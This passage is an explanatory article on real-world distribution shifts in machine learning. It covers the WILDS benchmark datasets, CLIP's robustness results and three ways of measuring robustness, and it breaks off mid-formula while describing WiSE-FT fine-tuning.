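# Real-world distribution shifts where large-scale pretraining helped little

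## Distribution shift, pretraining and three ways to measure robustness

Machine-learning models are usually applied to data that differs somewhat from their training data. For example, a company may train a classifier on slides from a few hospitals and sell it to others, or ecologists may train one on photographs from existing cameras and then install new cameras. This difference is called a distribution shift, and it often lowers accuracy. One common remedy is pretraining, which means training a model on a very large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. Pretraining raised accuracy under shift by wide margins on some well-known test sets, but the gains were smaller or uneven on many of the shifts that arise in medicine, Earth observation and ecology. How small these gains look depends partly on what one measures.

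Detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes is a simple example of distribution shift. A laboratory stains thin slices of tissue and scans them, and a model then predicts whether a small patch of the scan contains tumour. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained such a model on patches from several hospitals. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the same hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital that was not in the training data. Half of the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would score 50%, and the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing at the new hospital, although the task was the same. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that hospitals differ mainly in their staining.

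### The terms

A domain is one source of data within a dataset, such as a hospital, a camera trap, a country or a year. Koh and colleagues treat each domain d as having its own distribution P_d over inputs and labels, and the whole dataset as a mixture of domains. In their notation the training data follows

P_train = Σ q_d P_d,

where the weight q_d is the share of domain d. The test data follows the same sum with different weights, so a shift between domains amounts to a change of weights. For the tumour classifier, the test hospital had weight zero in training, which made it an entirely new domain. In other cases every domain appears in both training and testing but the proportions differ. That is a subpopulation shift, and there researchers usually report the score on the worst domain, because a good average can hide a bad result for a small group.

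In-distribution (ID) test data consists of new examples from the same source as the task's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) test data comes from a different source. The 93.2% above is an ID score and the 70.3% is an OOD score. Both terms refer to the task's training data, not the pretraining data. Sketches therefore count as OOD when the task's training set consists of photographs, even if the model was pretrained on millions of drawings from the web.

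A pretrained model needs some adaptation to the task, and the method used affects robustness. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish the common options. Full fine-tuning continues training the entire model on the task's labelled data. A linear probe leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its features, the numbers into which the model converts each image. Zero-shot use involves no training on the task's data. The user describes the classes in words, and the model matches images to the descriptions. Full fine-tuning typically gives the highest ID accuracy of these methods, but it also exposes the model to whatever is peculiar to the training hospitals, which zero-shot use does not.

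### Why more data looked like the answer

Much of the early evidence concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They separated synthetic shifts, which alter existing images with noise, blur or imitation fog, from natural shifts, which use unaltered images collected in a different way. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models are less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but people score about equally well on both, so harder pictures probably don't explain the models' drop.

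Most existing robustness techniques helped little on these natural shifts. Robustness to synthetic image changes also predicted robustness to natural shifts poorly. After adjusting for each model's ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05 for robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that an attacker computes to cause an error.

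Training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped only slightly. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a model trained with 300 million extra images from a collection internal to Google narrowed the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same collection did no better under shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Taori and colleagues also cut the ImageNet training set by factors of 2 to 32. Accuracy fell, but robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts did not change, so the better models do not seem to have benefited from simply having more images of the same kind. The experiment covered only training sets smaller than ImageNet, and the effect of data might be different at larger sizes.

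They concluded that even a thousand times more data left models far from closing the gap, and that progress would probably need new algorithms. The same results could also be read more hopefully. If varied data was the only thing that had worked, perhaps nobody had yet trained on enough of it.

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, strongly supported that reading. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text, to pick the right text for a given image out of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. To classify photos of cats and dogs, a user can supply phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and check which one the model rates as the more likely match. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *CLIP*, that zero-shot CLIP equalled the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the labelled training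 images, and that it closed the "robustness gap" between benchmark accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

The gains on individual test sets were very unequal. Compared with an ordinary ImageNet model of the same ImageNet accuracy, zero-shot CLIP scored higher by about

- 6 points on ImageNetV2;
- 35 points on ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings;
- 40 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes;
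- 51 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions;
- 74 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

The last figure partly reflects how ImageNet-A was built. The set contains only images that one particular model got wrong, and Taori and colleagues found that among models better than that one, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Scores on such a set can rise quickly without any special robustness. At the other end, the 6-point gain came on the test set that most resembles ImageNet. The same contrast appeared later when Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the largest with a billion parameters. On ImageNetV2, none exceeded the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score by more than 1.80 points, while on ImageNet Sketch some exceeded it substantially.

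OpenAI conjectured that the gap CLIP had narrowed arises because ordinary models "cheat" by optimizing only for the benchmark, like a student who revises from past exam papers. CLIP had never trained on the benchmarks in question. To test the conjecture, the company fitted a linear probe to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training data. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other datasets chosen to test robustness did not rise. The result fits the conjecture well enough but doesn't explain where the zero-shot model's accuracy on those seven datasets came from. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues later traced the robustness gains mainly to the diversity of the training data.

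The announcement also reported that zero-shot CLIP still generalized poorly to kinds of image that its pretraining data had not covered. It read handwritten digits with 88% accuracy, against 99.75% for people, and did only slightly better than chance at counting objects or judging the distance to the nearest car. The CLIP team also reported weak zero-shot results on specialised tasks such as classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in lymph nodes. These results reveal little about distribution shift, since a model can be equally poor at every hospital. But they suggested that web data might thinly cover such fields, where a change of hospital or region matters a great deal.

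AI safety researchers also doubted that scale would be enough. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed robustness as one of four problem areas and noted that driving systems still failed in rare road situations despite internet data and petabytes of driving data. The paper focused mainly on extreme events, but it also proposed that benchmarks focus on "wild" distribution shifts that cause large drops in accuracy.

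### Three measures

Suppose a pretrained model does better than an ordinary one on data from a new hospital. There are at least three ways to measure the improvement.

The plainest is absolute OOD accuracy, the share of correct answers on the new data. Next comes the OOD gap, which is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy; for the tumour classifier it was 93.2 − 70.3 = 22.9 points. The third measure, effective robustness, needs a little more explanation. On many shifts, if one plots a large number of ordinary models with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other, the points fall close to a straight line after a rescaling of the axes. The line therefore gives the OOD accuracy to expect from a model with a given ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the amount by which a model beats that expectation:

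effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. The models that fix the line have no extra pretraining and no special treatment for robustness. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Ordinary models score 80% ID and 60% OOD. A pretrained model scores 88% and 68%, and the line through the ordinary models predicts 68% OOD for any model that reaches 88% ID.

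| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD gap | Line's prediction for OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 60% | 0 |
| Pretrained model | 88% | 68% | 20 points | 68% | 0 |

OOD accuracy rose by 8 points, the gap stayed at 20 points and effective robustness is zero. A paper could correctly report that pretraining clearly improved accuracy on new data, that it did nothing about the drop, or that it added no robustness. The claim that pretraining "helped little" therefore depends on which of the three measures it refers to. A hospital choosing between these two models should take the pretrained one, since 68% OOD accuracy is better than 60%, whatever the reason for the gain. Effective robustness matters more to someone deciding what to try next, because a value of zero means that any other way of reaching 88% ID accuracy would be expected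 to give the same OOD accuracy.

The measures can also disagree about which of two models is more robust. Taori and colleagues imagine one model with 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy and another with 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on OOD data, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. They would call the first more robust, though few people would deploy it.

The measures also disagree in real results. On ImageNet-A, ordinary models better than a ResNet-50 quickly narrow the gap as their ImageNet accuracy improves, so a shrinking gap there is not a sign of effective robustness. The linear probe on CLIP widened the gap by raising ID accuracy almost 10 points, while average accuracy on the other datasets stayed the same.

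High effective robustness can even accompany lower accuracy on the shifted data. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand the tiny image changes described above, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of whether models stay correct across neighbouring video frames. But ResNet-50 models with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ResNet-50 without it. The training had lowered ordinary accuracy so much that the line predicted very low accuracy on the shifted frames, and the models exceeded that prediction. For this reason Taori and colleagues also measure how much an intervention changes OOD accuracy, and regard it as useful only when both this change and effective robustness are positive.

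Each measure has a limitation. OOD accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that handles the shift well from one that is simply better at the task. The OOD gap can mislead when the new data is inherently harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat heads, which are harder to pick out where farmers grow the crop more densely, so a detector might score lower in such a region even if all its training data came from there. To check for this, researchers can train a model on data from the new domain and see how well it does, but labelled data from that domain is often scarce.

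Measuring effective robustness requires a linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy, and the tumour classifier shows barely any. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models from scratch on the same lymph-node data. Among those with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. ID accuracy therefore predicts OOD accuracy too poorly to set a useful baseline for pretrained models. Comparisons on this dataset have to use OOD accuracy and the gap between ID and OOD accuracy, measured over enough training runs to tell a real improvement from a lucky one.

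## The WILDS datasets and the performance drops they measured

To build WILDS, Koh and colleagues started from existing collections and, with advice from specialists in each field, divided most of them anew, so that the test data came from new hospitals, cameras, countries or years. A dataset had to meet three criteria:

- Standard models had to do substantially worse on OOD data than on ID data.
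- The task, the metric and the division into training and test data had to reflect a plausible use. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and testing it at night would not qualify, since any serious training set would include both.
- The training data had to offer what Koh and colleagues call "potential leverage". It had to include several domains, with the domain marked on each example, so that an algorithm had some chance of learning what different hospitals or cameras have in common.

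In five of the datasets, the test domains are entirely new. In CivilComments, a set of online comments, all the domains appear in training but some are rare. The other four datasets combine new domains with changed proportions of known ones. The distinction affects which remedies are possible, because a developer can give a rare group more weight in training but cannot do this for a new hospital that has no training data.

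### Four of the datasets in detail

**iWildCam** contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The model assigns each photograph one of 182 labels, nearly all of them animal species, and each camera is a domain. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation (the data for choosing a model's settings) and 48 to the OOD test. The ID test uses photographs that the training cameras took on other days. Each camera has an unchanging background and regularly photographs the same kinds of animals, so a model can learn to associate a background with a species, which doesn't help at a new camera.

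About a third of the photographs show no animal at all, so plain accuracy is a poor guide, and the metric is macro F1 instead. For each label, precision P is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of photographs with that label that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels in the test set, so a rare antelope counts as much as the "empty" label. A model that called every photograph empty would be right about 34% of the time, but its macro F1 would be below 1%. The drop from the ID test to the OOD test also looks larger in macro F1, which fell from 47.0 to 31.0, than in average accuracy, which fell from 75.7% to 71.6%.

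**Camelyon17**, the lymph-node dataset, consists of 96 by 96 pixel patches, each labelled by whether its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. The metric is average accuracy. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the validation data, and the fifth supplies the OOD test data.

Two details of this split probably enlarge the drop. First, Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive. The same models scored 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, although the 84.9% is somewhat inflated because the team also used the fourth hospital to select the models. Second, the ID score comes from other patches of the same 30 slides that supplied the training data.

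**FMoW** (Functional Map of the World) consists of satellite images, which the model sorts into 62 kinds of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. Each domain pairs a year with a world region. The training images date from before 2013 and the OOD test images from 2016 or later, and no location appears in both. All five regions appear in both periods, though Africa and Oceania have the fewest images. The metric is accuracy in the worst region, so a model must handle later years in every region to score well.

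The low OOD score on FMoW comes from Africa, where accuracy fell from 69.1% on images from before 2013, well above Europe or Asia, to 32.3% on later images. The other four regions scored between 55% and 60% on the later images. Africa had few training images, but so did Oceania, which had the highest accuracy of the five regions, so a shortage of images can't be the whole explanation. Koh and colleagues point to a different mix of buildings in Africa, with far more single-unit housing and fewer recreational facilities, and suggest that the continent may have changed more over the period.

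**PovertyMap** is a regression task. The model predicts an index of household assets, computed from surveys, for 19,669 places in 23 African countries. The input is an eight-channel satellite image, including one channel for light at night. The domain is the country and whether the place is urban or rural. Visual signs of wealth may differ between countries. For example, metal roofs indicate wealthier households in Kenya and Uganda, but might not elsewhere. Koh and colleagues split the countries in five ways, each time with 13 or 14 for training and four or five others for the OOD test, and averaged the results.

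Koh and colleagues measure performance on PovertyMap by the correlation between the predictions and the survey index. They compute it separately for urban and rural places and report the lower value, because a model can reach a fairly high overall correlation just by distinguishing urban from rural places. In new countries, the overall correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, while the lower of the urban and rural correlations fell from 0.57 to 0.45.

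The other six datasets cover cells, molecules, crops, text and code.

| Dataset | Input | Prediction | Domain | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of human cells | Which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received | Experimental batch | Average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule, as a graph of atoms and bonds | Results of 128 biochemical tests | Scaffold, a group of molecules with similar structure | Average precision, which rewards ranking true positives first |
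| GlobalWheat | Overhead photograph of a wheat field | Boxes around the wheat heads | Imaging session (place, time and sensor) | Accuracy, averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Whether the comment is toxic | Demographic identity mentioned | Accuracy on the worst group |
| Amazon | Product review | Star rating | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Python code | Next element of the code | GitHub repository | Accuracy on class and method names |

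### Separating the shift from a harder test

The difficulty of the test data can greatly affect the measured drop, as in GlobalWheat, the source of the earlier example of densely planted wheat. Its training images come from Europe and its OOD test images from Australia and North America. The detector scored 77.1% on new images from the European sessions and 51.2% on the OOD test, an apparent loss of 25.9 points.

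Koh and colleagues call this comparison train-to-train, because both the training data and the ID test data come from the training domains. A fair comparison with a model trained only on the test domains would need as much labelled data from the test domains as from the training domains, and none of the ten datasets has that much.

As a compromise, the team uses a mixed-to-test comparison. They replace part of the training data with data from the test domains, keeping the total amount about the same, and then evaluate the ordinary model and the model trained on the mixed data on the same remaining test images. For wheat, the mixed model scored 63.3% and the ordinary model 49.6%. This gap of 13.7 points is about half the train-to-train figure.

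Results for single sessions help separate the two causes. In two sessions at Maricopa, Arizona, even the mixed model scored only 48.9% and 34.7%, because the photographs have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat heads. The ordinary model scored only 17.9% and 16.0%, so those fields were both hard and unfamiliar. In four sessions in Kansas, the mixed model scored between 68% and 74% and the ordinary one between 48% and 54%. A detector trained in Europe handles those images badly even though they are not especially difficult. In the one Canadian session, the two models scored almost the same, at 78.3% and 77.1%.

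The choice of comparison changed the gap on every dataset where Koh and colleagues made both.

| Dataset | Train-to-train gap | Mixed-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| FMoW | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| RxRx1 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| PovertyMap | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The correction can make the measured drop larger or smaller. On RxRx1, the train-to-train comparison made the drop look too small, mainly because the ID test set happened to include a slightly larger share of a cell type on which the model does poorly. The mixed-to-test comparison has its own bias, because the mixed model has to fit the training and test domains at once and may do worse on the test domains than a model trained only on them.

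This bias is probably strongest on Camelyon17, where Koh and colleagues moved only one of the ten test slides into training. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, recovering about half of the loss. They think 82.9% likely underestimates what a model properly trained on that hospital could do, and their main results keep the train-to-train gap of 22.9 points.

On iWildCam and Py150, Koh and colleagues made only the train-to-train comparison. They divided each dataset's hundreds or thousands of domains at random, so the test domains should be about as hard as the training ones. This is less certain for iWildCam because individual cameras differ so much. Macro F1 was 37.4 on the 32 validation cameras and 31.0 on the 48 test cameras, partly because different species appear in the two groups. Koh and colleagues expect the drop from training to test domains to remain under a stricter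 comparison, but leave its exact size to future work.

### The 2021 results

The main results come from ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over the training data. Koh and colleagues trained each model at least three times and averaged the scores. The last column lists each model's pretraining data.

| Dataset | Metric | ID comparison | ID | OOD | Gap | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
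| iWildCam | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | ImageNet |
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | None |
| RxRx1 | Average accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 | ImageNet |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 | Not stated |
| GlobalWheat | Average session accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 | ImageNet |
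| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | General text |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | ImageNet |
| PovertyMap | Lower of urban and rural correlation | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Not stated |
| Amazon | 10th-percentile accuracy | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 | General text |
| Py150 | Class and method accuracy | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 | Source code |

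The gaps are not comparable across datasets because the metrics and the ID comparisons differ. CivilComments has the largest gap, but its ID figure is the average accuracy over all test comments, and its OOD figure is the accuracy on the worst of 16 groups within the same test set. Each group contains either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities. The gap therefore measures inequality between groups rather than a loss on data from a new source. Some groups may also have less reliable labels, but Koh and colleagues could not test this because those groups were too small to train on separately.

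On Amazon, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer was 53.8%, which is 18.1 points below the average of 71.9%. Only about 3.5 of those points come from the reviewers being new, since the 10th percentile was 57.3% for reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data. The rest reflects luck and lasting differences between reviewers. Each reviewer has only 75 test reviews, so accuracy is low for some of them by chance, and the 10th percentile would be 65.4% even if all reviewers were equally easy.

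The gap also depends on the validation data used to select the model. Koh and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by performance on a separate OOD validation set, such as Camelyon17's fourth hospital. When they used ID validation data instead, the Camelyon17 model reached 98.7% on the training hospitals and 65.8% on the test hospital. The gap grew from 22.9 to 32.9 points, mostly because the ID score improved.

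### Seven of the ten models were already pretrained

The models for iWildCam, RxRx1, GlobalWheat and FMoW started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The models for CivilComments and Amazon were fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT, a small language model pretrained on general text. The Py150 model was a fine-tuned version of CodeGPT, which was pretrained on CodeSearchNet, a collection of source code. Only the Camelyon17 model certainly started from scratch. Koh and colleagues describe the networks for OGB-MolPCBA and PovertyMap without mentioning pretraining.

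So at least seven of the ten drops occurred in pretrained models. For these datasets, the question is whether more or better pretraining helps, because the baseline already includes some. The image models had a modest amount by later standards, since ImageNet is much smaller than CLIP's training data. ImageNet also contains little that resembles stained cells or satellite images.

Koh and colleagues did not compare these networks with the same networks trained from scratch on the same data, so we cannot tell how much the pretraining had already improved their OOD scores or narrowed their gaps. The Camelyon17 model does not provide that comparison, because its data and metric differ from those of the pretrained models.

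CodeSearchNet, which was used for pretraining, shares some repositories with Py150, so a test repository could be absent from the fine-tuning data but included in the pretraining data. Koh and colleagues prevented this by putting every shared repository in the training set. This is much harder to do for a model pretrained on a large part of the web, especially if its developer has not published the data.

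Koh and colleagues encouraged others to try additional pretraining but planned a separate leaderboard for it, so that results from better training algorithms would not be ranked against results from more data. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) describes WILDS 2.0, which added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets. According to the WILDS project page, the labelled data and metrics stayed the same, so later scores remain comparable with those from 2021.

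### Training methods designed for shifts

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that use the domain labels. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the model's features. IRM (invariant risk minimization) penalizes features for which the best linear classifier differs between domains. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the error on the domain where it is currently highest, instead of the average error.

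Outside CivilComments, only CORAL on iWildCam improved on ordinary training, raising macro F1 slightly from 31.0 to 32.8. Several results were much worse than ordinary training. IRM scored 15.1 on iWildCam, and CORAL scored 59.5% on Camelyon17, against 70.3% for ordinary training. On most datasets, the search over settings selected the smallest penalty the team tried for CORAL and IRM.

On Py150, CORAL reduced the gap between ID and OOD accuracy from 7.5 to 4.7 points and IRM reduced it to 3.0, but only because both lowered ID accuracy more than OOD accuracy. OOD accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9% with CORAL and to 64.3% with IRM.

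On CivilComments, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, and CORAL and IRM reached about 66%. These gains probably came from balancing the classes. Toxic comments are a minority in the training data, and ordinary training that sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often reached 69.2%. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.2% to 89.8%. Reweighting works here because the training data includes the neglected groups.

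These trials were not the best test of the three methods. Koh and colleagues reused most of the settings they had tuned for ordinary training, and they note that CORAL was originally meant for use with unlabelled data from the test domain. But the methods failed consistently across very different kinds of data, which agrees with earlier findings on other benchmarks. A developer in 2021 therefore had no general method to rely on for a new hospital or camera, so larger-scale pretraining was an obvious thing to try.

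### Real shifts that caused little or no drop

WILDS included only datasets with a large performance drop, so the drops in all ten are not evidence that most real-world shifts cause drops. Koh and colleagues acknowledged this and described several candidate datasets that they left out.

In one driving dataset, models had to recognize whether each of nine kinds of object, such as buses and pedestrians, appeared in an image. A model trained on images from New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. When the training set included both day and night, accuracy was 89.7% on images taken outside daytime, compared with 87.1% on in-distribution images, which mixed day and night. Other researchers had found clear drops on the same dataset when the task was to draw boxes around objects or outline them. The size of the drop seems to depend on the task as well as the data. For example, tail lights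 are probably enough to tell that a car is present at night, but not to draw a box around it.

Models that predict star ratings from reviews did only slightly worse on reviews written after their training data. Koh and colleagues trained one on Amazon reviews written up to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. In each year, it scored at most 1.1 points lower than a model trained on the later years. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, the largest gap was about 3 points.

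Results for new categories of Amazon product were more mixed. A model trained on reviews of books, films, kitchen goods and electronics had 75.2% accuracy on clothing reviews, against 83.0% for a model trained on clothing reviews, but the gap was modest or absent for most other categories. Training on four categories instead of books alone, with the same number of reviews, usually improved accuracy on new categories by a point or two.

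WILDS excluded a dataset of New York police stops for a different reason. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. With the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, about 36% of the model's positive predictions were correct for white pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians. A model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better for them, at 13.1%, so unfamiliar data did not cause the gap. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records are less informative for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

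WILDS also excluded some shifts because they were too hard. In one genomics task, a model predicted where certain proteins bind to DNA in new types of cell. Performance dropped sizeably, but the results varied widely between cell types and training runs. For one of the two proteins, models trained on several cell types scored 54.1 on those same types, whereas models trained and tested on a single type averaged 62.4. The network or its inputs could not capture the variation even without a shift, so a more robust training method would have had little chance of helping. Medical records pose a similar problem when a hospital changes its procedures or its definition of a diagnosis, because the older data may not show what the new labels mean.

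WILDS is therefore a collection of shifts that hurt performance but that its designers thought models had some chance of handling. Researchers can use it to show that a method fails on realistic shifts in several fields, and one failure is enough to refute a claim that the method works everywhere. However, the collection doesn't measure how often a new hospital or a later year hurts performance, and an average over its ten datasets doesn't estimate the drop that a typical user should expect.

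The selection matters especially for judging pretraining because most of the standard models were pretrained. A shift that ordinary pretraining already handled well would have shown little drop and failed the first criterion. This may have happened with the review datasets, where fine-tuned versions of BERT, a pretrained language model, performed well on reviews from later years. Without a version trained from scratch, one can't tell whether BERT's pretraining was the reason. If it was, WILDS excluded some of pretraining's successes, and the remaining datasets were a harder test for larger pretrained models than a random sample of real-world shifts would have been.

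## How much pretrained models improved WILDS scores

Pretraining on unlabelled data from the same field, such as photographs from other camera traps, clearly helped on only two WILDS datasets. Fine-tuning CLIP and similar models, which had learned from hundreds of millions of web images, raised out-of-distribution scores much more, although some of the rise came from bigger networks and better training methods.

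### Unlabelled data from the same field

Hospitals, camera traps and satellites produce far more images than anyone labels. For WILDS 2.0, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples, which made eight of the datasets 3 to 13 times larger. Camelyon17 gained about 600,000 patches from the test hospital, none of which are in the test set. iWildCam gained 819,120 photographs from 3,215 additional cameras, but none from the test cameras.

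*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* tests several ways to use this unlabelled data. One is self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns from a task whose answers come from the data itself and is then fine-tuned on the labelled examples. For images, the paper uses SwAV, which sorts images into clusters and trains the model to put differently altered versions of the same image in the same cluster. For text, it trains the model to predict hidden words.

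In self-training, the model produces its own labels. Noisy Student, the most successful version, first trains a "teacher" on the labelled data. The teacher then labels the unlabelled images, and a "student" trains on both sets, with strong random alterations to the images. The student can become the next teacher.

The table gives out-of-distribution scores on each dataset's usual metric. For self-training, it shows the best of the methods the team tried. Ordinary training used no unlabelled data.

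| Dataset | Ordinary training | Self-supervised pretraining | Best self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 91.4 | 86.7 |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 36.3 | 37.8 |
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 29.0 | 32.1 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| GlobalWheat | 50.5 | Not tested | 49.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | Not tested | 27.5 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

The gain on Camelyon17 was large. SwAV reached 91.4% at the test hospital and 92.3% on ID data, so the gap almost disappeared. The standard deviation between training runs also fell, from 7.4 points to 2.0. However, SwAV's pretraining data included unlabelled slides from the test hospital. The result is therefore more relevant to developers who can collect slides from a customer before delivering the model.

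Much of the improvement on Camelyon17 did not need unlabelled data. Ordinary training scored 70.8% with unaltered training images and 82.0% with random changes to those images, including their colours. Random colour changes imitate differences in staining between hospitals.

On FMoW, Noisy Student added 3.0 points and SwAV added 1.5. The "unlabelled" images come from the test years, and the team also had the true labels for them. A model trained on those labels scored 58.7%, so the methods achieved only a small part of the gain that labels would have given.

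None of the methods helped on iWildCam, and SwAV lowered macro F1 by about 3 points. Again the extra images themselves were useful, because training with their true labels raised the OOD score from 32.2 to 44.0. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the extra cameras may have differed too much from the labelled ones. Programming errors are unlikely to explain the results, since nearly all the same methods beat ordinary training on a standard test of transfer from photographs to sketches.

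The models for the two text datasets had already been pretrained on general text that probably resembles online comments and reviews, so more such text may have added little. Even with true labels, the extra data raised the Amazon score by only 2.2 points and the CivilComments score by 2.8, so a shortage of data does not seem to be the main problem.

### Zero-shot CLIP

CLIP was pretrained on a much larger and more varied dataset, but it did badly on WILDS without training on the tasks. In *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Chi, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested two of its image models, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14. On Camelyon17, ViT-B/16 scored 50.1%, which is chance, and ViT-L/14 scored 64.2%, while the 2021 baseline scored 70.3%. On FMoW, accuracy in the worst region was 14.5% for ViT-B/16 and 13.3% for ViT-L/14, compared with 32.3% for the baseline.

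On iWildCam, the two models labelled 14.9% and 28.7% of photographs correctly. Labelling every photograph as empty would have been more accurate, at about 34%.

Zero-shot use is difficult partly because it depends on the class names. *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024) leaves zero-shot CLIP out of its Camelyon17 comparison, arguing that the two categories have no semantic meaning. Zero-shot accuracy can also be low without a shift to new hospitals. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) report in *Finetune like you pretrain* that zero-shot ViT-B/16 scored only 56.5% on PatchCamelyon, a similar tumour-detection task with no such shift.

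These weak models have very small OOD gaps. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, zero-shot ViT-B/16 had a macro F1 of 8.7 on iWildCam's ID test and 11.0 on its OOD test. The model had not trained on either group of cameras, so both were equally new to it. Judged by the gap alone, it would be the most robust model in this section.

The results were very different on DomainNet, a collection of images of everyday objects in six styles, including photographs, sketches and clip art. Chi and colleagues report that zero-shot ViT-B/16 averaged 57.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on five styles and testing on the sixth gave 44.4%. The model could already recognize the classes before fine-tuning made it worse. Its zero-shot performance on WILDS was much weaker, so training on the task was essential.

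### Fine-tuning methods that try to keep pretrained features

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights of the pretrained model and the classifier on top of it, which can overwrite features useful on OOD data. Several methods are meant to limit this damage.

LP-FT first trains a linear probe, then fine-tunes the whole model starting from that probe. The order matters because a randomly initialized classifier makes large errors at first, and ordinary fine-tuning corrects them partly by changing the pretrained features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that ordinary fine-tuning changed the features of in-distribution images more than those of out-of-distribution images, so the two no longer matched. With LP-FT, both sets of features changed 10 to 100 times less than with ordinary fine-tuning.

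In the same experiments, a linear probe beat ordinary fine-tuning on out-of-distribution data when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large, but fine-tuning could do better when the features were poorer.

**WiSE-FT** averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. If θ₀ stands for the zero-shot weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights, the final model uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

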